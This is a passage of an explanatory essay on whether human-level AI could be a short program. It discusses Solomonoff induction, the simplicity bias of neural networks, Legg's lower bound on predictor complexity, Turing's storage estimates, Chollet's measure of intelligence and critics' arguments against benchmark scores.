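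Cannell bases his account of the brain as a universal learning machine on such cases. Such a machine starts with an initial preference among possible programs, a reward system that defines success, and a general learning procedure. Everything else comes from experience. An infant machine would consist of a small amount of learning code and a large store of random noise, which learning gradually replaces with useful programs. A large brain region therefore doesn't necessarily need much genetic information. For example, a simple repeated growth pattern could produce the about 200 million nerve cells in the primary visual cortex.

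The opposing view is that evolution gave the mind many specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of differently structured regions, many involved in different mental activities. Nielsen adds that all known cultures share complex behaviours such as music, dance and swearing, and that particular abilities tend to be located in the same parts of everyone's brain.

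Nielsen replies that different structures can arise from common principles. Cannell would expect brains that start with the same wiring and receive similar data to form similar regions. But we would also expect a consistent layout if the regions were innate, so it doesn't favour either side much. The ferret experiments are better evidence, because Sur's team changed the data and left the genes alone. Their result still covers only swaps between parts of the cortex. Cannell himself attributes the reward system, the rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits to the genes, and he admits that one could smuggle any innate ability into the machine's initial preferences.

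Even if Cannell is right, his theory supports only part of the commenter's case. It makes building a learner look easier, but it gives no reason to expect the finished program to be small. He expects the machine's initial preferences to take up very few bits compared with the model it eventually learns. A newborn's learning machinery could therefore be simple even if an adult's mind is enormously complex.

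Nielsen estimates that the human genome holds far less information than the brain's wiring, so we should be able to understand the brain's basic design. Despite his optimistic examples, he doesn't believe that anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, or an easily described neural network that does. He still recommends acting as though such a program exists, because optimism leads people to try things they otherwise wouldn't, and they may learn enough to write a longer program that works. Microgpt doesn't refute him, since a model that invents names falls far short of his standard of intelligence. A program of similar length that reached human level after training on more data would refute him, unless he counted the data as part of the program.

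### The bias towards simple functions

A learner that could produce anything might still tend to produce simple things. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 2^7, or 128, possible combinations. A function assigns an output to each combination, so we can write it as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

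Nearly all of these functions look like random noise. Fewer than 2^21 of them, about two million, have descriptions of 20 bits or less, so the chance of picking one of those uniformly at random is less than one in 10^32. Mingard and colleagues gave neural networks random weights and recorded which functions the networks computed. They measured the complexity of each function by how well its 128-bit string compresses. Simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely.

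A network with a single artificial neuron shows why. Suppose the neuron multiplies each of the seven inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If all seven weights are negative, the total can never be above zero, so the output is always 0. When each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this is 1 in 2^7, or 128. If we instead picked at random from all the possible functions, the chance of getting "always 0" would be 1 in 2^128. The exact sizes of the negative weights don't matter, so a vast number of settings produce the same simple function.

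Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit any 64 examples perfectly, and a learner with no bias among them would get half of the test cases right on average. The trained networks did much better than that when the target function was simple and little or no better when it was complex. Starting with more widely spread weights weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions, and they then did worse on simple targets. This is good evidence that the bias contributes to the networks' success, although seven binary inputs are much simpler than photographs or prose.

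A bias towards simple functions doesn't ensure that the trained function is simple. The bias applies only among functions that fit the data, and complicated data can rule out all the simple ones. A model that has learned the capitals of 200 countries must store the answers somehow, however strong the bias.

The LessWrong commenter interstice points out a further limit of the research on this bias, which proves only that a function computed by many weight settings must be simple. Solomonoff induction is universal because it has the converse property, that every simple function gets a large share of the settings.

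The proven half follows from counting. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,024 functions can each have a probability of at least 1/1,024. If we number these functions, 10 bits are enough to pick one out, in addition to a fixed description of the network and how its random weights are chosen. But this doesn't rule out simple functions that almost no setting of the weights computes. So even if human abilities had a short program, we couldn't infer that a neural network would be likely to find it.

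### Deep learning as a cheap approximation of Solomonoff induction

Some researchers think that the resemblance to Solomonoff induction explains why neural networks work. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, the researcher Lucius discusses the idea with two critics, Kaarel and Dmitry. Lucius recalls first watching a video that explained deep learning. He had heard that computers could now learn, so he assumed that someone had found a trick for generalizing from old data to new data, but he kept replaying the video and couldn't find one.

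Lucius proposes that the explanation is how many settings of the weights produce each function. He compares this to running a random string of 20 bits as a program. If "alternate" takes 5 bits and the computer ignores the rest, 2^15, or 32,768, of the strings are versions of it. If the rival rule "alternate for six places, then write 1 forever" takes 10 bits, only 1,024 strings are versions of that. "Alternate" is therefore 32 times as likely, exactly as in Solomonoff induction, though nobody has told the computer to prefer short programs. Lucius suggests that weights behave like these strings. A simple function leaves many weights free to vary, so more settings produce it, and a local method such as gradient descent is more likely to end up at one of them.

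For this to work, the network has to behave roughly like a general-purpose computer with limited running time, with its weights as the program. That makes the proposal more definite than the claim that machine learning approximates Solomonoff induction in some sense, which Sterkenburg dismissed as nearly empty. Lucius's version predicts which functions should occupy more of the space, so it could be false.

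Lucius presented this argument in slides for a small talk at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He says the derivation involves a lot of hand-waving, calls the slides a toy story, and says that posting them without a giant disclaimer was "very stupid of me".

Dmitry's main objection is that a solution can take up plenty of space and still be impossible to reach. Gradient descent changes a network a little at a time, so there has to be a path of improvements from a random starting point to the solution. His example is the parity problem, which has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a hidden subset of them. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule is simple, since 100 bits are enough to specify the subset. Each example gives one equation about the subset, so a little over 100 random examples will usually determine it, and a laptop can solve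 the equations almost instantly.

Gradient descent struggles because a nearly correct answer scores no better than a useless one. If the hidden set has 50 members and the network has identified 49 of them, its output depends on whether an odd number of those 49 inputs are 1. That output is right when the missing input is 0, which is exactly half the time, so the network does no better than guessing. The gradient therefore provides almost no information about how to improve the network until the whole set is right.

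Parity is evidence against the idea that training finds whatever Solomonoff induction would prefer, but it doesn't prove that a trained network can never solve such problems. Dmitry says that a network that has already learned some language and logic could solve parity by a more roundabout method. The network would then contain a more elaborate program than parity requires. Lucius accepts that what gradient descent can reach matters a lot, and says the slides left it out for simplicity.

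Kaarel is more doubtful that anything like gradient descent could be the core of intelligence. Evolution also works by small changes, and it has had trouble producing wheels, a simple idea that people came up with by thinking. He believes that such a process couldn't reach most mathematical concepts either, because people invent them by thinking about which concept they need. He sees language, logic, toolmaking and the habit of investigating how to think as more central, and he expects people to keep adding useful ways of thinking forever. If he is right, there is no single algorithm of intelligence to find, just as there is no single formula for mathematics.

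Lucius replies that a learner which moves locally from one second to the next needn't do so over longer periods. Someone designing a car can first imagine a world where wheels turn without an engine, find a design that works there, and return to the real problem with a better starting point. The rules for choosing what to think about next could be crude at first and improve through the same kind of learning. Kaarel accepts that a system produced by gradient descent might learn to invent concepts by thinking, though he suspects this could take something beyond current methods. Their remaining disagreement is about whether a simple learner can acquire the more sophisticated ways of thinking by itself. The commenter's step from data to human abilities also depends largely on the assumption that it can.

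A commenter on the LessWrong post *approximating solomonoff induction* doubted the comparison. The commenter argued that finding the best fit is still NP-hard when the search is limited to fast programs or neural networks, and that gradient descent finds only local optima, settings that no small change can improve. Their evidence was that neural networks hadn't produced strong AI in the 1970s, which shows little about what such networks can do with more data and faster computers. Cannell recalls that neural networks trained by gradient descent worked on small problems in the 1980s but didn't scale well then, and that theorists expected local optima would always be an obstacle. He argues that networks with far more weights than they need can often get past local optima. A model can be accurate without being the best one, which may still be infeasible to find.

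Artemy Kolchinsky, another LessWrong commenter, discusses a closely related proposal, that training implicitly searches over "effective programs" and favours simple ones. He separates the claim that networks tend to learn functions that work on new data from the claim that a search over programs explains why. The evidence from the Boolean experiment concerns only inputs and outputs, and it supports the first claim. Establishing the second would require looking inside trained networks and finding something like programs there.

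### Why the bias succeeds

Some people think that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Sterkenburg questions whether it does. The theory's limit on total error is tightest when the best rule is short, but the proof works however the learner weights the rules. If a learner gives half of its total weight to the rule "alternate for six places, then write 1 forever", the same proof shows that it will do at most one bit worse than that rule. Every bias comes with a strong guarantee for the rules it favours, so the guarantee gives us no reason to favour some rules over others.

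Suppose a network has seen 64 of the 128 outputs of a Boolean function. Among the 2^128 possible functions, those that match the seen outputs include every combination of the other 64 equally often, so every learner gets half of the unseen outputs right on average. If a network does better than chance on simple functions, it must do slightly worse than chance on the rest taken together. Saying that neural networks have a simplicity bias therefore doesn't explain why that bias works on photographs and text.

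Defenders can answer that the preference for simplicity works because the world is full of simple patterns. Newton's laws, for example, are short and cover a wide range of motion. This answer is circular if "simple" only means "easy for a neural network to learn", but Mingard and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring complexity with a compression method that doesn't involve networks. Researchers could run a similar test on real data by checking whether networks do best on the data that compress well by some independent standard. The match won't be perfect, because parity is simple by any reasonable standard and networks struggle with it.

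Proponents of this view can also say that they don't need to explain why short learners succeed. If an engineer has trained an accurate model with a short learner, then a short learner was enough for that job. This is a good reply for abilities that learners have already acquired, but it doesn't cover abilities that no learner has yet acquired. To predict that the same learners will acquire those too, proponents need some reason to think that the remaining abilities suit the learners' inductive bias as well as the earlier ones did.

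## The case that powerful predictors must be complex

Engineers can't design a short learner whose bias suits all data, or even all fairly simple data. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. A theory of prediction that computers can use therefore can't be both as short and as general as Solomonoff's.

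The wish for such a predictor comes from a condition in Solomonoff's guarantee. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) explains that guarantees of this kind hold only if the rule behind the data is among the learner's hypotheses. A learner facing unfamiliar data can't count on that, so it's safest to include every rule that a program can express.

### The theorem and its proof

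In Legg's setting, the data are an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The predictor is also a program, which reads the symbols so far and always gives a guess at the next one. Legg puts no limit on its running time, memory or the amount of data it sees.

A predictor p can *learn to predict* a sequence x₁x₂x₃... if there is a finite number m such that

p(x₁...xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

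The predictor makes no errors after some point, but it may make a million first, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. The complexity of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, which here means the length of the shortest program that writes the sequence out forever. Every sequence that has such a program also has a predictor barely more complex than the sequence itself, since the predictor can contain that program and read off the next symbol.

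But no predictor can learn all of them. As in Putnam's argument, we can run any predictor and write the opposite of each guess, which gives a contrary sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Legg adds a bound on how complex this sequence is. A program for it needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to flip each guess and feed the result back in. If that instruction takes c bits, the contrary sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, and c is the same for all predictors.

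The majority rule predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if they are tied. Before any symbols arrive there is a tie, so the rule predicts 0 and the contrary sequence begins with 1. Now 1 is more common, so the rule predicts 1 and the next symbol is 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The contrary sequence is 101010..., about as simple as a sequence can be, and the majority rule gets every symbol wrong.

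The theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It doesn't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the contrary sequence is at most c bits more complex than p. Writing K(p) for the predictor's complexity, we get K(p) + c > n, or

K(p) > n − c.

If c is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to a million bits must itself have more than 999,900.

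A predictor that combines short rules still has a sequence it can't learn. The rule "predict the opposite of the last symbol", with 0 as its opening guess, learns 101010... after one error. Its contrary sequence is 1111..., which the majority rule learns after one error. A combined predictor could follow whichever rule has made fewer errors so far, and the majority rule when they are tied. It learns both sequences, but its contrary sequence is 100 followed by 111000 repeated forever, and both original rules also keep making errors on it. Legg applies the same construction to all predictors shorter than n bits. At each step, whichever predictor has made the fewest errors so far is wrong, so the lowest error count keeps rising and every predictor makes errors forever. A single sequence can therefore be too hard for all of them, and Legg shows that its complexity need be only slightly more than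 n.

### A predictor that almost meets the limit

Legg also describes a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n and is only a little longer than n bits. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and predicts the next symbol by copying it from a program whose output matches the data so far. No general procedure can tell which programs will stop or get stuck, so Legg builds in h, the number of these programs that write forever. After seeing k symbols, the predictor waits until h programs have each written k + 1 symbols, then chooses a match among them. Once k is large enough, only the programs that write forever reach k + 1 symbols, and the predictor settles on a correct one.

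There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h takes at most n + 1 bits to write. Marking where h ends takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) more bits. For n = 1,000, the total is 1,021 bits plus a constant for the rest of the code, so the lower limit of n − c is nearly the best possible.

Almost all of this predictor's length is thus information about which programs never stop. The predictor has to contain this information from the start because it can't learn it from the sequence. This is a very different kind of complexity from the vocabulary, facts and skills that people usually mean when they call a mind complex.

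Nobody can compute h in general, and Legg shows that searching for a proof doesn't help either. A program could search through all the proofs in some formal system until it found one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. The program would need only a description of the formal system, the search code, and the number n. If the description and code take 1,000 bits, the whole program for n = 1,000,000 is about 1,030 bits long. But the predictor would have a complexity of nearly a million bits, so no 1,030-bit program can print it. A consistent formal system therefore contains no such proof, even though such predictors exist. Legg estimates that with reasonable choices the problem begins at an n of around 1,000.

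He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Neural network research has been largely experimental, but the theorem does little to explain why, since engineers don't need a proof that their network will learn every sequence.

### What the theorem leaves open

A short program can learn to predict some very complex sequences, though people in online debates about AI sometimes cite the theorem as proof that a program must be as complex as the data it predicts. In a counterexample from Legg's own paper, the tiny rule "always predict 0" learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, including one that begins with a billion coin tosses. A short program that looks for repetition is more useful. Given a billion coin tosses repeated forever, a sequence with a complexity of about a billion bits, it makes about half a billion errors in the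 first round and stops making any early in the second.

The theorem requires complexity only from a predictor that learns *every* sequence up to n, and people fall far short of that. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) describes a program he had set up on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict how it would answer an untried number. Neural networks also fall short, as their trouble with parity over 100 inputs shows. A program could match a person or a network without meeting the theorem's condition for any large n, so the theorem gives no minimum length for a human-level program.

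A more forgiving standard would be success on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, study learners that must label new cases after seeing some labelled ones. As with the Boolean functions, no learner beats chance on average if every possible labelling counts equally. They find equal weighting odd, because it implies that after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one. If simpler labellings count for more, as in Solomonoff induction, some learner can beat chance. They call this result "extremely weak" because the improvement may be tiny. They also give a method that does well on all structured problems when the training examples are good, but it is computable only in the limit, which means that its answers eventually settle but there is no way to tell when they have.

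The failure in Legg's proof may barely lower a predictor's average performance when sequences are weighted as in Solomonoff induction. A predictor of 64,000 bits, the length of microgpt, must fail on some sequence with a complexity of up to about 64,000 bits. A sequence that complex has a weight of about 2^−64,000. The predictor may also fail on much simpler sequences, as the majority rule does, but the theorem doesn't show that it must.

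The sequences that make complexity necessary are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, computes the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. It can fail only on slower sequences, and no one will ever collect much data from a source that slow, because by the 300th symbol 2^n is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

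But that short predictor is a form of exhaustive induction, and no one could run it for long. After 100 symbols it would need about 2^202 steps, compared with roughly 2^90 operations in the largest training runs. Legg points out that his theorem still holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because flipping a guess takes almost no time. If a predictor takes at most a second per symbol, the program that writes its contrary sequence takes barely longer and is only c bits longer than the predictor. A short, fast predictor must therefore fail to predict some sequences that programs nearly as short and fast can produce.

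This version is more relevant to real learners, which have to be fast. But it shows only that each learner fails on some data, which is the same weakness Guerzhoy found in the Ingenia theorem. To write a contrary sequence, someone needs a copy of the predictor and has to contradict its prediction at every step. People don't write books or hold conversations that way, so a short, fast learner might still learn everything that matters for human abilities.

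### Complexity acquired in training

The length in Legg's theorem is that of the predictor's code before any data arrive, so it corresponds to the learner. The data don't count toward this length, however many symbols the predictor reads. The theorem therefore sets no direct minimum for the weights of a trained model.

A simpler argument does give a lower bound. Once a predictor has stopped making errors on a sequence, it can generate the rest by taking its own predictions as input. Its code and the contents of its memory at that point therefore form a program for the rest of the sequence, so their combined length can't be much less than the complexity of what remains. The program that looks for repetition has short code, but it has to keep a billion coin tosses in memory. "Always predict 0" needs no memory, because only 0s remain.

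The weights of a language model serve as this memory. But language models are often wrong about the next word, so they need to contain only the regularities that make some words more likely than others, not everything in the text. How complex the model must be depends on how complex those regularities are.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly favoured methods based on human understanding, only for general methods to overtake them by using more computation for search and learning. He also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. Researchers should instead build in only the methods that can discover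 that complexity, he argues.

Sutton can therefore accept that learners are simple and still reject the LessWrong commenter's conclusion that human abilities don't require great complexity. His history of AI is better evidence about how to build it than about what minds contain. It suggests researchers couldn't write down a compact version of what people know, but one might exist that nobody can find.

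Things can also look complex because they take a long time to compute from a short description. Hoang and Guerraoui give the example of Romanesco cabbage, whose cones are made of smaller cones, much like a fractal that a very simple procedure can produce by repetition. They believe that much real-world data has this property. Even so, they conjecture that most such data, and most of the problems people want to solve with it, have a Kolmogorov complexity above 10^9 bits, and that good approximations do too. Their examples support the claim that the data takes a long time to compute better than they support the claim that it requires a long program.

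Some people on AI forums also argue that a simple learner must learn complex algorithms to be of much use. Someone who has learned addition can add two ten-digit numbers that they have never seen together. There are nearly 10^20 such pairs, so they can't have memorised the answers and must have learned a procedure. A general intelligence would need procedures for a great many tasks, and those procedures could be complex even if the learner is simple.

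Addition is an awkward example for this argument, because the procedure is far shorter than the table of answers it replaces. A person needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The conclusion depends on there being many procedures with little in common. Ten thousand procedures of 10,000 bits each would take up 100 million bits if they shared nothing, but far fewer if most were variations on a handful of methods. We can't work out the total from this argument.

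### Turing's billion bits

In 1950, Turing had already proposed a simple learner that would acquire complex contents. Instead of programming an adult mind, he suggested programming a child's and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Turing produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people might write the adult program by hand in fifty years if they threw nothing away. At 365 days a year, that comes to about 1.1 billion digits.

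Turing also saw that education must supply enough information to fill the notebook. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives at most one bit from each, so a billion bits would take at least a billion of them. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. Training on text largely avoids this limit.

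Turing guessed that a program would need at most 10^9 bits of storage. He cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, preferred the lower ones, and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking. He would be "surprised if more than 10^9" were necessary to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. In this game, now known as the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. Hoang and Guerraoui treated his upper guess as a minimum, and as a number of synapses rather than bits of storage.

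The estimate later grew. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues credit Turing with the observation that the brain has 10^15 synapses. They suppose that 1 per cent of these are essential for human-level conversation and infer that a model needs 10^13 parameters, or weights. At 16 bits each, these weights would occupy 1.6 × 10^14 bits, 160,000 times Turing's figure. Hoang and Guerraoui, who are among the co-authors, had supposed in their own paper that only one synapse in a million was critical. Neither paper measures the fraction of synapses that conversation requires, so the difference between their estimates comes from what they assume.

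El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that they are oversimplifying, but they think a fuller account of the brain would only raise the minimum. But counting synapses can't establish a minimum, because the size of one system that can hold a conversation doesn't rule out a much smaller one. Language models with far fewer than 10^13 weights already converse fluently, which is strong evidence that conversation doesn't require that many.

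El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that people now expect these models to do more than any one person can. A large model can memorise all of Wikipedia, which draws on the work of experts in a vast range of subjects. The researchers infer that fully satisfactory language processing might require models orders of magnitude larger than those of the time. But a program that only had to match one person could leave out most of Wikipedia, so the size of these larger models would overstate the complexity of human-level ability.

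## The case that accurate data models say little about general intelligence

A program can converse fluently and still lack other abilities a human-level program would need. The argument from successful learning assumes that human abilities require little more than accurate models of data and good heuristics. Several critics accept that machines model data accurately but reject that assumption.

### Surfaces and rules

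Under *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a reader asked Kosoy why her arguments didn't also rule out existing object recognition and chess programs. She replied that none of her arguments linking AGI to NP apply to narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. Narrow systems, she said, don't approximate Solomonoff induction, don't reason about uncertain mathematical statements, and can't take on whatever problem their owner gives them. She said people do seem to be good at finding patterns, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and solving problems in a very wide variety of fields. So an accurate model of photographs isn't a counterexample to her conjecture.

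Her distinction between two kinds of pattern explains what she thought was missing. Suppose we plot cats and dogs by weight and ear length. A simple classifier draws a straight line between the two groups, and a neural network can bend the line. With more measurements, the line becomes a surface in a space of many dimensions. This works because similar animals lie close together.

Prime numbers don't cluster like that. The number 1,000,003 is prime, but both its neighbours are even. Separating the primes below a million from the other numbers would take about 157,000 cuts in the number line, and none would help with numbers above a million. The rule "divisible only by one and itself" takes a few words and covers every whole number above one. Kosoy's other example is noticing that all the shapes in a collection are convex, or free of dents.

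The number line example makes neural networks look weaker than they are. A network that receives a number's digits can do arithmetic in successive layers, and a large enough one could test any number of a fixed length for primality, though training might not find the right weights. The reader who claimed that statistical methods already learned such rules listed several methods, including mixture models, but gave no demonstration. Mixture models describe data as overlapping clusters, which is close to what Kosoy said statistical methods do.

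A better reply is that language is also data. To complete the sentence "The first prime above a million is", a model must have the answer stored or compute it. Books contain proofs and physical theories, so a perfect model of text would have to continue those correctly too. But real models aren't perfect. If one word in a million depends on a difficult calculation, a model that gets all of those words wrong can still have a very low average error.

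Another reader doubted that people have general intelligence, if it means solving every solvable problem with limited resources. If they don't, a human-level program could be easier to create than a general one. Kosoy's definition is less strict, but she didn't measure how well people meet it.

Kosoy named proving theorems and formulating theories of physics as creative tasks at which narrow AI fails. Her critic considered theorem proving fairly narrow once someone has written the axioms and rules of inference precisely, though people were still better at it than programs. Physics is different because a physicist has to start from unstructured observations. A system trained by gradient descent that found proofs requiring new ideas would count against Kosoy's view. One that worked out a new physical law from raw observations, and chose for itself which quantities mattered, would count more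 heavily because it would be much harder to dismiss as narrow.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays well, we can infer a general ability to learn. IBM's Deep Blue, however, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without the general abilities that many people in the 1970s thought a chess program would need. What its builders had learned applied to little besides similar board games.

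Chollet argues that developers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge or adding data. A program could store a good move for each of billions of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, copy the move from the most similar stored one. With enough entries it could play very well, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those it had stored. Chollet thought that the deep learning models of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

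His formal measure applies to the learner, which he separates from the trained model that it produces. For each task, take the shortest program that performs well enough, and call it S. The measure then uses three quantities, each expressed as a fraction of S's length:

- Priors (P) are the information about S that the learner contains before it starts practising.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that practice supplies and the learner doesn't yet have. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again when practice repeats it.
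- Generalisation difficulty (G) is the information about S that we would still lack if we had the untrained learner and the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice cases.

Each task then contributes

skill × G / (P + E)

to the learner's intelligence. Chollet weights each contribution by how much we value the task and by how reliably the learner succeeds, then takes the average over all the tasks in question.

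Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. If the learner starts with 200 of those bits and practice supplies the other 800, P + E is 1. If the shortest program for the practice cases would leave us 500 bits short, G is 0.5 and the ratio is also 0.5. A slower learner with the same priors might need 1,800 bits of experience because it must see the same things repeatedly. Its P + E would be 2, which halves the ratio to 0.25.

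If the developers add data until the practice cases cover almost everything in the test, the shortest program that solves the practice cases will also pass the test. G then falls to about zero, and the task contributes almost nothing to the learner's intelligence, however skilful the trained model is. Building the solution into the learner has the same effect, because the learner starts with all the information it needs.

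For simple functions in the Boolean experiment, G would usually be close to zero, because the shortest program that fits the training examples would be the function itself. Yet most people would say that the networks had generalised. Chollet admits that his definition of G may seem counterintuitive and defends it with an example of points on a line. The point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true, so the simplest rule is "true above zero". A third point, at −0.1, is true. The simplest rule gets it wrong, but copying the label of the nearest known point gets it right. If the third point were false, the results would be reversed. The example shows that the simplest fit can fail, which is a reason to keep considering other hypotheses, as Solomonoff induction does.

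Chollet's argument does not imply that an intelligent learner must be a long program. He thinks people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry, and he recommends building these into AI systems. But he doubts that people have vast amounts of innate knowledge that other species lack, because evolution can encode only a little information in the genes. He could therefore agree that a learner may be fairly simple while denying that today's accurate models are evidence of intelligence.

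Other researchers define intelligence differently. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a language model as intelligent in any domain where it consistently gives correct answers, even if its weights are frozen and it can't learn, and treats efficiency as a separate dimension. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that measuring learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. For example, a learner that starts slowly and then speeds up might rank below another after ten hours of practice and above it after a hundred. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argue that large language models already have human-level intelligence. None of this refutes Chollet, since he doesn't claim to have the one true definition, but it means that defenders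 of successful learning needn't accept his.

They can also reply that an ability learned from a large amount of data is still an ability. Someone who needs a translation doesn't care how much text the translator learned from. This is a good answer for tasks with plenty of data. But people can also learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, and a human-level program would need to do that too.

An observation could refute Chollet's view that deep learning produces little more than elaborate lookup tables, though not his definition of intelligence. Nobody can calculate his measure of intelligence exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so he recommends comparing how much experience systems with similar priors need to reach the same skill. It would count against his view if a trained system needed no more practice than a person on tasks that were new to both the system and its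 developers. He designed ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles with about three examples each, for such comparisons. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that success on ARC might reflect only an aptitude for that class of puzzle.

### Minds as complex systems

Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise much better. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They reasoned that it would have to emulate human dialogue, and that no program can do so because there can be no mathematical models of how people behave in dialogue.

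Language models have made the first premise much harder to defend. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can’t do*, reply that these models "do not know anything" and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. But the premise was about behaviour in dialogue, and a program could converse as people do whether or not it knows anything.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a more general argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, which exchange energy with their surroundings, change with context and have no stable set of possible states. They class the human organism as a complex system and hold that mathematics can describe such systems only partially, as a weather forecast does the weather.

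The formal part of their argument uses ergodicity, the property that the average over one long run of a process equals the average over many separate runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a player who wins once and loses once goes from $100 to $150 to $90, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is more than $13,000, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 50 cents.

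Learning theory guarantees that a model with low error on enough training data will also do well on new data, provided that both come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing, and so no sample of past behaviour can guarantee that a model will do well in the future.

A model of a non-ergodic process can still succeed, even though its success isn't guaranteed. The gamble that Landgrebe and Smith use as an example is non-ergodic, yet a one-line program can simulate it and predict both of its averages. They say that real complex systems lack the regularity that makes this possible. Their case therefore depends on human behaviour having too few recurring patterns to learn from, but the success of language models is evidence that it has a great many.

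Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much of AI. In his view, an AI system needn't copy the brain's inner workings if it can do what the brain does, and its abilities need only fall within the human range. People can't predict a conversation or a busy road exactly either. Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith often refer to "existing" or "known" mathematics, which leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet. He also points out that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes those systems as algorithmic.

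### Simulating a brain

An argument from physics challenges Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility more directly. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate a person's brain and respond as that person would. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they can't answer that the mind is non-physical.

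Critics of the argument from physics correctly point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also argue that a simulation would need the exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, which nobody could measure. This is a strong objection to building a particle-by-particle simulation, but it doesn't rule out a human-level program found another way, such as by training. Even at one bit per particle, the starting state would take up 10^17 times as many bits as Turing guessed a program would need, so the argument from physics gives no useful estimate of how short a human-level program could be.

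Landgrebe and Smith's third answer is that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events and couldn't forecast an open environment. This holds the simulation to a higher standard than the person. They say that people can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation of a person with that ability would have it too.

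### Why they distrust benchmark scores

Landgrebe and Smith also reject test scores as evidence that machines are acquiring general intelligence. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that they had seen them in training. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, but some of the flawed tests had the opposite effect because they rejected correct solutions.

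Their more general point is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They accept that flaws in the tests can't prove their thesis, since a model may have an ability even if a flawed test fails to establish it.

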